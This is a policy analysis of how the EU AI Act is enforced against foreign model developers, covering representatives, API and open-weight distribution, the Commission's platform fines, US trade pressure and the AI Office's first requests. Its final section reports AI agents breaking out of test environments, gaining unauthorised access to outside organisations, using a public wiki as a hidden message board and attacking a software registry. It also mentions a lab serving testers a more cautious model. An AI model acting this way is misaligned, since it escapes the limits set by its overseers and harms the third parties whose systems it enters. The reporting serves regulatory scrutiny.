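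The Dutch fine on Locatefamily.com shows the weakness of fining a company for having no representative, since such a company often has no European assets either. The AI Office could not collect the money from a representative even if there were one, because the Act's fines under the model rules apply to providers. Article 54 also does not forbid European customers to use a model whose developer has no representative.

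### One lab and three ways of selling

Suppose a lab in Singapore has developed a model with systemic risk and has no staff, office or bank account in the EU. A Spanish software firm wants to use the model in a tool that summarises contracts. The answers below follow the Commission's guidelines, which no court has tested.

| How the firm gets access | Provider of the model | Who holds the documents | Whom the AI Office can fine |
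|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the lab | Lab | Lab, with a copy at its representative | Lab |
| Through a US cloud reseller | Probably the lab | Lab, with a copy at its representative | Probably only the lab |
| Terms forbid EU use, but the lab sells to the firm in Spain | Probably the lab | Lab, probably with no representative | Lab |
| Terms forbid EU use, and the firm gets access abroad and breaks them | Spanish firm | Lab | Spanish firm |

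If the lab sells directly to the Spanish firm, it is supplying its model to a customer in the EU, so it has all the duties of a provider. It must give the firm enough information to build its contract summariser properly. Spanish authorities supervise the summariser, but it is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the firm has few duties of its own.

The guidelines treat a developer as the provider when it uploads a model to a repository that another company hosts. The same probably applies when a cloud service offers the model under the developer's name. It is less clear who the provider is when the cloud company sells the model under its own brand, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has one developed, and a company that only rebrands a finished model has done neither.

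A cloud company that hosts the model may hold its weights and have records of who used it, but the AI Office sends its formal requests for documents to the provider. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers importers and distributors of AI systems but does not mention importers or distributors of models. The cloud company may therefore have no duties under the model rules, even if it has more European assets than any other company in the chain.

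If a lab's terms forbid EU use but it knowingly sells API access to a Spanish firm, the terms will probably not protect it, because the Commission's exception is for models that a lab first supplied outside the EU. The exception fits better if the firm's American subsidiary buys the access and the firm then launches its tool in Spain, in breach of the terms.

The Spanish firm would then have to give the AI Office technical documentation, a summary of the training data and an assessment of systemic risk, all for a model it can access only through an API. The lab has the information the firm would need but no legal duty to share it. The AI Office could fine the firm, but realistically it could at most get the firm to stop using the model.

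The firm would also have a good argument in court that it doesn't meet the Act's definition of a provider, because it neither developed the model nor had anyone develop it. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice. If the court agreed with the firm, the duties might return to the lab or apply to no one.

Terms that forbid use in the EU also leave the developer with the problem of proving that a use there was unauthorised. Slaughter and May asks, about AI systems, how a foreign provider could show this without simply pointing to its own terms. A lab that forbids European use but accepts European billing addresses would have a weak case. Blocking European traffic and closing offending accounts would make the case much stronger.

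### Which levers would work?

A developer that sells a model only through an API can withdraw it from European customers within minutes by switching off their access, and those customers have no copy to keep using. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also accept a developer's promises to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding.

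All of this depends on the developer's cooperation, because the rules for models give regulators no power to order a cloud company or internet provider to cut off a developer that refuses.

The developer's European revenue may matter more than the fine. A lab that earns 15% of its turnover in the EU would lose five times the maximum fine in revenue every year if it left. It therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, but only if refusing would lose it European customers.

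Downstream customers can put some pressure on the developer. They need its documentation to meet their own duties, and a bank or hospital may refuse to buy from a lab that cannot show it has a representative. They can also report breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

Regulators have less power over these customers than they had over Clearview's customers. The Swedish police broke data protection law by using Clearview, so the Swedish authority could fine them. A firm that uses a model whose developer has ignored the AI Act does not necessarily break the Act itself. National authorities can act if the firm's own product is unlawful, but a product such as a contract summariser may comply even if it runs on a non-compliant model.

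Cloud companies are the more promising target. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all resell other developers' models and have large businesses in Europe. They could require a developer to appoint a representative and provide complete documentation before they list its model in their European regions. They have no clear duty to do so as resellers, so the AI Office would have to persuade them. A lab could also still sell directly, but a small lab that gets most of its European sales through one cloud service could hardly ignore that service's conditions.

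**Blocking by location** means refusing requests from European internet addresses or from customers with European billing details. A European user can get around this with a virtual private network, a foreign subsidiary or a reseller that doesn't check where its customers are. When OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, Chinese companies could still use its models through Microsoft's cloud.

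Such blocks work well enough against ordinary businesses, which want invoices and reliable service, but badly against someone who wants to misuse a dangerous model and is willing to hide. Outsiders may also struggle to check a partial restriction, because a developer can offer different versions in different regions. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

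### Downloadable weights cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer switch the model off. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, released the weights of its flagship model Hy4 on 20 November 2026 for others to download and run, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). A recall would only stop new downloads from Tencent's official pages, because the company could delete the files there but could not retrieve the copies people had already made.

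The AI Office therefore has to raise any serious concern before the release. Afterwards, it has few other companies to act against, because the host of the repository is not normally the model's provider, and a European firm that runs its own copy becomes a provider only if it modifies the model heavily.

Open weights do help regulators in one way, because evaluators can test a downloaded model on their own computers without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot change that copy during the test. A developer that sells only through an API controls who can access the model and which version they test.

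A licence can forbid use in Europe, but it cannot stop anyone from copying the files. Tencent's (2025) licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The ban covers API services built on the model and the use of images it generates in those places. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence's use restrictions in their own agreements, and Hong Kong courts hear disputes over the licence.

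Some Europeans do take such terms seriously. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for image-making software, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use another Tencent model with the same exclusion and publish the resulting videos. The exclusion may deter careful hobbyists, but it doesn't prevent careless ones from using the model.

Tencent's exclusion of Europe is probably clear enough to meet the Commission's test. If it failed, Tencent would need a representative and full documentation for the model, because its licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption. The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use the model without restriction, apart from limited conditions such as crediting the developer or proportionate safety rules. It rejects licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, and Tencent's licence requires such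 permission for companies with more than 100 million monthly users.

### What Chinese developers have done

Training data summaries are the most useful public evidence, because every provider must publish one, including those with open-source models. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, counted them in early August 2026. The Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, though it names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the Chinese companies that had recently released models.

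This is strong evidence of a gap, but it does not prove that all those companies were breaking the law. Some may argue that they have kept a particular model off the EU market. The AI Accountability Lab found summaries, including Google's and Anthropic's, very hard to locate, so it may have missed some. It left out models that have until August 2027 to comply, so the later deadline for older models does not explain the 20 missing summaries.

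American developers had gaps too, but the large ones have published something the AI Office can criticise. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it might not need a separate one if Sol is built on Luna. Most of the published summaries earned a C for transparency, and none listed the specific websites that the developer had crawled.

It is much harder to tell which Chinese developers have appointed a representative. Article 54 requires the representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but does not require anyone to publish it. An official public list of these representatives would be cheap to produce and would let European customers check before they buy.

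Chinese companies' limits on European use are not consistent either. Tencent has excluded Europe before, but in August 2026 it announced that users worldwide could try its Hy3 model for free in its WorkBuddy app, and that businesses could reach it through Tencent's cloud service. If "worldwide" includes the EU, as it seems to, the older exclusions are irrelevant to Hy3. Tencent has then placed the model on the EU market and owes the AI Office the same duties as an American competitor.

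DeepSeek's dealings with data protection authorities suggest persuasion can work on a Chinese developer. *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that the company eventually took meaningful steps to fix problems. It says the company responded unevenly to different regulators partly because of market incentives and how much leverage each regulator had. It also calls the representative that the GDPR requires "an important enforcement lever". That seems too optimistic unless the company wants to stay in Europe.

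### Does an API make control easier?

The argument that the AI rules can reach a developer that sells only through an API starts with control: every request passes through servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. The developer can fix a dangerous fault for all its customers at once, cut off a user who is planning an attack, and keep logs for investigators. If the AI Office asks for a restriction, the developer can apply it the same day. It could do none of this with weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

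But all these controls belong to the developer. A regulator dealing with an unwilling API-only lab has no premises to search and no assets to seize. The AI Office can open an account and test the model's answers, much as the French regulator tested Google's cookie buttons. It cannot tell from the answers what data went into training or how well the lab protects its weights. A lab could also recognise the tester's account and serve it a more cautious version of the model.

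Rules on serious incidents are the hardest to enforce against a developer that sells only through an API. The European Commission expects developers to report major security breaches, including theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model copies itself out of the developer's systems. Outsiders may see no sign of either, because the API can keep working normally. The AI Office would depend on the developer's honesty, a representative that resigned, or a whistleblower to find out.

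The Commission can partly make up for the shortage of evidence by asking developers for information and for access to their models. It warns that developers outside the Code of Practice may receive more of these requests, because it knows less about how they comply. The requests burden a lab that intends to answer them, but a lab with no presence or assets in the EU could ignore both the requests and any resulting fine.

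Selling through an API therefore makes it easy for a developer to comply if it wants to, but does little to force it to. The AI Office has the most leverage over a lab that has many European customers and reaches them through a large cloud company, because that company can enforce conditions the Office cannot. It has the least leverage over a lab that sells directly, earns little in Europe and is willing to leave.

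## Is the European Commission a stronger enforcer, and does US pressure restrain it?

Under its newer digital laws, the European Commission decides cases against large platforms about twice as fast as Ireland's data protection regulator does, but most of its recent fines are no larger relative to turnover than the Irish regulator's. US pressure has delayed some of the Commission's decisions and may have reduced some fines, but the Commission has kept opening cases against American companies and fining them. The Commission also enforces the AI Act against frontier developers, so its record may predict their treatment better than the GDPR record does.

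### The Commission's cases against large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to act against illegal content. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", the large companies through which businesses reach consumers, so that smaller companies can compete with them.

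The DSA's strictest rules cover services that about 10% of the EU population uses each month (Peers, 2026). Only the Commission can enforce those services' duties on systemic risk, and it can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*). The cap is 10% under EU competition law, which the Commission has enforced for decades, and 10% under the DMA, rising to 20% for repeat offences.

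The table shows the main cases the Commission has decided. Shares of turnover use the corporate group's revenue for the year before the decision, except for X.

| Case | Opened and decided | Months | Fine | Share of turnover | What changed | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite (DSA) | April 2024, August 2024 | 4 | None | None | TikTok withdrew a rewards feature from the EU | None |
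| Apple (DMA) | March 2024, April 2025 | 13 | €500 million | 0.14% | New terms and fees for apps that link to outside offers | Apple appealed |
| Meta (DMA) | March 2024, April 2025 | 13 | €200 million | 0.13% | A clearer choice of less personalised ads | Meta appealed |
| Temu (DSA) | October 2024, first half of 2026 | 14–20 | €200 million | 0.4% | Temu has to correct its risk assessment | No ruling yet |
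| X (DSA) | December 2023, December 2025 | 24 | €120 million | About 5% of X's own revenue | The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 | Pending |
| Google Search and Play (DMA) | March 2024, July 2026 | 28 | €890 million | 0.25% | Google is testing new search results | No ruling yet |
| Google Android (competition) | April 2015, July 2018 | 39 | €4.34 billion | 4.4% | Android users can choose a search engine and browser | Google lost in July 2026, after a small reduction |
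| Google advertising technology (competition) | June 2021, September 2025 | 51 | €2.95 billion | 0.9% | Google offered changes short of a break-up | Google said it would appeal |
| Google Shopping (competition) | November 2010, June 2017 | 79 | €2.42 billion | 2.5–3% | Rival shopping services can bid for places in Google's results | Google lost in September 2024 |

### Faster under the new laws

The five DSA and DMA cases that ended in fines took between 13 and 28 months. The median case, Temu's, took at most 20 months, compared with a median of 43 months for Ireland's platform cases.

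Much of the difference comes from the laws. The DMA lists what a gatekeeper must and must not do, and sets the Commission a target of deciding within 12 months of opening a case. The Commission came close to that target with Apple and Meta. In a competition case, it usually has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and prove that the company's conduct could harm competition. The three competition cases in the table took 39 to 79 months, so when the Commission has to prove this much, it can be as slow as Ireland's regulator.

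The AI Act gives the Commission no deadline for cases against model developers. The Act's documentation duties are about as easy to check as the DMA's rules, so cases about them could move quickly. The duty to reduce systemic risk is closer to the DSA's duties, which the Commission has been slower to enforce.

As with the Irish cases, the slowest DSA investigations are not yet in the table. The Commission opened its main case against TikTok in February 2024 and one against Facebook and Instagram that April. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes only preliminary findings on these platforms' addictive features and on children's use of them. Adding these two cases to the five fines would raise the median to 24 months. The fine on X also covered only part of the case against it, leaving open the questions of illegal content and manipulation.

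In her answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it was taking "swift and decisive action" on the DSA. At the time, the Commission had not fined anyone under the law. That November, the DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) attributed the slow pace partly to a complex legal framework. Nine days later the Commission issued its first fine, against X, 28 months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms. Ireland's regulator took 31 months from the start of the GDPR to fine its first large platform, so by that measure the Commission was only slightly quicker.

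### Most of the recent fines are small

The DMA fines on Apple, Meta and Google were 1.3% to 2.5% of the law's maximum for a first offence. Temu's fine was about 7% of the DSA's maximum. The Irish fines on Google, TikTok and Meta were 3% to 27% of the GDPR's maximum, so the Commission has not been harsher under its new laws than Ireland's regulator has been under the GDPR.

If the AI Office treated a developer with €50 billion in turnover the way the Commission has treated Meta and Temu, the fine would be:

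€1.5 billion × 1.3% ≈ €20 million

€1.5 billion × 6.6% ≈ €100 million

Both sums are well below the €405 million that Meta's GDPR record would imply.

The fine on X is harder to judge. X is private, but press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $2.7 billion, or €2.5 billion. If only that revenue counts, the maximum fine was €150 million, and X was fined 80% of that. The maximum would be far higher if the Commission also counted the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that officials were considering this and that the fine could exceed $1 billion.

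The Commission's competition fines show that it can impose much larger penalties. Its Android fine against Google was 4.4% of a year's turnover, more than the GDPR allows. Google's competition and DMA fines now total €10.38 billion, according to Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act*. That total appears to exclude a €1.49 billion fine over search advertising, which the EU's General Court annulled in 2024. The Commission also loses cases, and a first AI Act fine would be attractive to challenge because it would rest on a new law and new technical evidence.

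### What the companies changed

The TikTok Lite case produced the quickest change. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users in vouchers for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok paused them two days later. That August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding promise to keep the rewards out of the EU permanently and closed the case (Cullen International, 2024). The AI Act's rules for models don't include the DSA's power to impose urgent measures like the threatened suspension.

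The Commission can change a company's conduct just by formally requesting information. LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people based on their membership in LinkedIn groups after the Commission sent it such a request, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Services Act Roundup* (2024). The AI Office can send similar requests to model developers.

Fines have led to slower changes. X's corrective plan came seven months after its fine, and the Commission called it an important step in the right direction, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The plan concerns the breaches X was fined for, which included letting anyone buy the blue checkmark that once signalled a verified identity.

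PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026) reports that Google had 60 days to comply with the July 2026 decisions or risk periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Google had already begun testing a new way of displaying its own services. According to Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890m Google DMA Fine*, the Commission called this "substantial progress towards compliance" but was still discussing how the decision should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written search answers. The Initiative for Neutral Search, a critic of Google, wants the decision to cover these too. It has a point, because a rule about lists of links will matter less as more people read generated answers instead.

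The Android case suggests that a company's compliance is not enough to show that enforcement worked. Google let users choose their search engine, but it still handled about nine in ten searches in Europe in 2025.

### The Grok investigation

The Commission's investigation into Grok on X is its closest precedent for a case about a model's dangers. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users made sexualised images with Grok. At least 23,000 of them showed child sexual abuse, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In early January 2026, the Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. X restricted Grok's photo editing in mid-January, and the Commission opened its investigation on 26 January.

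The investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rates the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, because of the companies' legal and technical links, so X had to include it.

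The Commission has already acted against poor risk assessments. It fined Temu partly because the company relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. In preliminary findings, it called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", as Sarah K reports. These cases are useful precedents for the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks, because a developer would repeat Temu's mistake if it copied general statements about AI risk into its report without testing its own model.

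The Grok investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle asks what the Commission can do about more disputed harms, such as disinformation, if it cannot enforce the law against plainly illegal content. That is a reasonable question to ask of the final decision, but ten months is not yet slow, since every case in the table that ended in a fine took longer. X had also restricted the feature before the investigation began, after public anger and threats from several governments, which made the case less urgent for the Commission.

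### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. The other teams do different work, such as supporting research and European AI companies. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

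Even if all 38 joined the two relevant teams, those teams would have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI estimates that only about 35 people now work on enforcement, and she wants them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

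Ireland's GDPR regulator offers a rough comparison for the AI Office. It had about 110 staff at the end of 2018, the year it opened many of its slowest platform inquiries, and roughly 250 by the end of 2024. Those staff also had to deal with thousands of complaints a year about everything from hospitals to security cameras. The AI Office's regulation and safety teams have 72 people between them, but their job is much narrower, because the office has only a few dozen model developers to supervise and members of the public cannot force it to take up a complaint.

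Expertise may be a tighter limit than staff numbers. Christoph points out that the Commission's DSA team could draw on years of experience with competition cases, whereas few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Most of them work for the developers, with their cooperation, or for a few governments. The AI Office can appoint outside experts from its scientific panel, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That should pay for some good tests, but it is a small fraction of what a leading developer spends on one model.

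The DSA has steadier funding because the largest platforms pay for their own supervision. The fees came to €58 million in the period Euronews (2025) describes. In 2024 the Commission hired 51 people to work on the law, sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine formal proceedings. Meta, TikTok and Google challenged the fees in five court cases. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act, but gave the Commission time to correct this.

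The AI Act has no such fee for model developers, so the AI Office has to compete for money from the EU's general budget. A fee would be fairer to taxpayers and would let the Office grow with the industry, but it would also give developers another decision to challenge.

### What the US government has done

The US government has objected to EU digital rules for years. Since 2025 it has also threatened European exports, companies and individuals.

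| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | President Trump orders officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules |
| August 2025 | The State Department tells its diplomats in Europe to lobby against the DSA |
| September 2025 | Trump threatens a trade investigation after Google's €2.95 billion fine |
| November 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick links lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules |
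| December 2025 | After the fine on X, the US Trade Representative names European companies that could face fees or restrictions |
| December 2025 | The State Department bars Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the country |
| July 2026 | Trump announces a trade investigation the day after Google's DMA fines |
| September 2026 | The Justice Department applies to support X's case against its DSA fine |

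Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that in December 2025 the US Trade Representative named DHL, SAP and Mistral AI among the companies that could face retaliation. Mistral is France's leading developer of general-purpose models, so the Commission already knows which European developer the United States might punish if it enforces the AI Act against American companies.

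The visa bans covered Breton, who had championed the DSA, and the heads of organisations that study or fight online abuse and disinformation. An American judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining one of them, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who is a permanent US resident. Such bans could worry officials and outside experts in a way that tariffs do not, because they target individuals and AI safety researchers often travel to the United States for work.

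The July 2026 investigation was to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section lets a president impose tariffs on countries whose practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Trump wrote that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe and that the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

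The threat does not seem to have become a tariff yet. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027, as Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports. But that proposal comes from a separate case, which USTR (2026) opened in March over excess manufacturing capacity in the EU and other economies, so it should not be counted as punishment for Google's fine. It does give American negotiators something to trade for changes to digital rules.

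### Did the pressure work?

The best evidence that US pressure affects the Commission concerns the timing of its decisions. The Commission had planned to announce Google's advertising fine on 1 September 2025. According to press reports at the time, it delayed the decision after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns about the effect on tariff talks. It announced the fine on 5 September. The Commission probably delayed its fine on X for longer. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing officials, that the Commission would not finish the case before the summer break, as it had aimed to, and would wait until the trade negotiations were clearer. It announced the decision in December.

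It is harder to tell whether US pressure lowered the fines. Reuters reported in early 2025 that Apple and Meta would receive modest fines, partly because the Commission wanted to avoid a clash with Trump, and the fines were modest. The short duration of the breaches is also an ordinary legal explanation, since the DMA's duties had applied only since March 2024. It explains less about Google's fines of July 2026, which covered more than two years and still came to only 0.25% of turnover.

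Google's case also took 15 months longer than Apple's and Meta's, although all three began on the same day. Politics may have contributed, but the cases differed in other ways. Google was negotiating changes to its search results, and Foo's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* describes "constructive" talks that made further fines unlikely. Those negotiations could have slowed the case even without US pressure.

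Against this, the Commission went ahead with several decisions at moments when waiting would have been easy to justify:

- It opened the Grok investigation about a month after the visa bans.
- It fined Google in July 2026 while Washington was preparing new tariffs to replace expiring ones, as Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) notes.
- It did so two days after Stanciuc reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) that members of Congress were calling for an investigation.

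Some of the most persuasive evidence that US pressure has not restrained the Commission comes from an opponent of the DMA. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained in *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) that the EU's "general approach to targeting U.S. companies has not changed" despite repeated warnings. ITIF was arguing for retaliation, so it had a reason to exaggerate European stubbornness, but it is unlikely to have written this if the threats had stopped the fines.

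The Commission denies that trade affects its cases. After the Justice Department backed X, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission enforces its laws "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In December 2025 the EU had promised to keep enforcing its rules "without discrimination" (*U.S. threatens retaliation over 'unreasonable' EU tech regulations*, 2025). The denial is credible about whether the Commission brings cases, but less so about when it announces them, given the trade commissioner's role in the Google decision.

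American critics object to the laws themselves as well as to the fines. Nearly all the gatekeepers are American, so a law for them mostly restricts American companies. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the EU's fines on Google alone exceed 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai. The figure is plausible if it combines the Android and DMA fines, but it compares penalties for more than a decade of conduct with one year's budget.

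The charge that the Commission discriminates against American companies is partly right about who pays the fines, but much less so about how the Commission chooses its targets. The DMA covers companies based on their size and market position, including TikTok's Chinese owner. Under the DSA, the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese company, more than it fined X. The AI Act will draw the same complaint because most frontier developers are American and most of the others are Chinese.

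In X's case, the Justice Department accuses the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", an argument that could matter directly to developers without a European office. The argument would be weaker under the AI Act, which expressly covers foreign developers. A ruling for X could still limit how far the Commission can go beyond a company's European subsidiary, for example by counting the revenue of its owner's other businesses.

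### One enforcer or many?

Replacing 27 national authorities with the Commission makes enforcement quicker, but it also puts the decision inside the institution that negotiates the EU's tariffs. The full college of commissioners normally approves a large fine, so a commissioner who wants lower tariffs on cars or steel can ask for a delay, as Šefčovič did. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent of their governments, and none of them negotiates trade. In August and September 2026, soon after Trump's threat, the Dutch and Irish authorities still imposed their large fines on Uber and Google.

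Having many authorities also raises the chance that one will act early. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the GDPR took effect and almost two years before Ireland first fined a platform. France could act because Google's Irish office did not yet count as its main establishment. Under the AI Act, if the Commission hesitates over a model developer, no national authority can act first.

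However, formal independence also has limits. A single American company's departure would hurt the EU far less than it would hurt Ireland, so the Commission can resist a company more easily than a small country's regulator can. But it is less able than that regulator to resist the US government. Frontier developers have applied their own pressure for years, and in a dispute over AI, which Washington treats as a matter of national power, they may be able to call on the US government as well.

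US pressure falls mainly on highly publicized decisions. Trump threatened tariffs over fines, but not over the roughly 100 requests for information the Commission sent to platforms in 2024. Officials can question a developer, test its model and negotiate changes without a vote by the commissioners or a press conference. The AI Office can therefore keep doing much of its work during a trade dispute, but if a developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission would have to decide whether to impose a fine that the US has promised to retaliate against.

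## Do the AI Office's first cases follow the GDPR pattern?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office has relied on talks and formal questions and has not fined any model developer. As in the GDPR's early years, the office has depended heavily on companies to report their own failures, and its most important case has started with an argument about what the law covers. That case concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the office had not opened formal proceedings in it by 6 December 2026.

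### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, and Microsoft also signed. xAI, which developed Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025.

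Meta has fought more GDPR decisions in the Irish courts than any other platform, so its refusal is consistent with its record. The refusal may lead the AI Office to ask Meta more questions.

### From dialogue to formal requests

Until August 2026 the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, which are meetings meant to improve how developers assess and reduce systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these developers, describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative. The Irish Commission's talks with AI developers before a launch work in much the same way.

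The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* said that the dialogues would continue and probably intensify after 2 August 2026, and that the office might use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. The office used one of those powers three weeks later.

| Sent in 2026 | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models, which the Commission has not named | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use |
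| 24 August | More than 30 AI companies | Copyright and training content |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Models that broke out of containment |

Press reports give different dates for the first requests. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* confirms that they went out that week. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the Commission publicly acknowledged them at its midday briefing on 1 September, which explains why some reports give a later date.

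The October requests were a separate step. The best evidence for them is *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which the European Commission published on 25 November. It names both companies and describes the questions.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests in August. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some developers got none because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission said it was in close contact with both companies, so they were probably left out. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which could include OpenAI and Anthropic.

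The August security questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The AI Office also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. The AI Office therefore seems to have chosen recipients based more on whether they had been responsive than on whether they had signed the Code.

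The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition law, a company that receives a simple request can be fined for a false answer, but the Commission must issue a binding decision before it can punish the company for not replying. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which a company that ignores the first request gets a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too. A company that wants to stall can therefore gain some time at the start.

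Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the answers to the August requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 30 or more replied.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

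The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated the OpenAI incident as a serious warning. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

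More came out in September. Cornelißen gives the sequence:

- On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.
- Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it.
- On 11 September researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, citing a Euronews report. It asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

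The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, contributed some of the questions after a special meeting on 9 October. Their involvement partly addresses the concern that the office lacks the expertise to question a frontier developer. The panel can also trigger a case by formally alerting the office to a systemic risk, which allows the office to evaluate the model.

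OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

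### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

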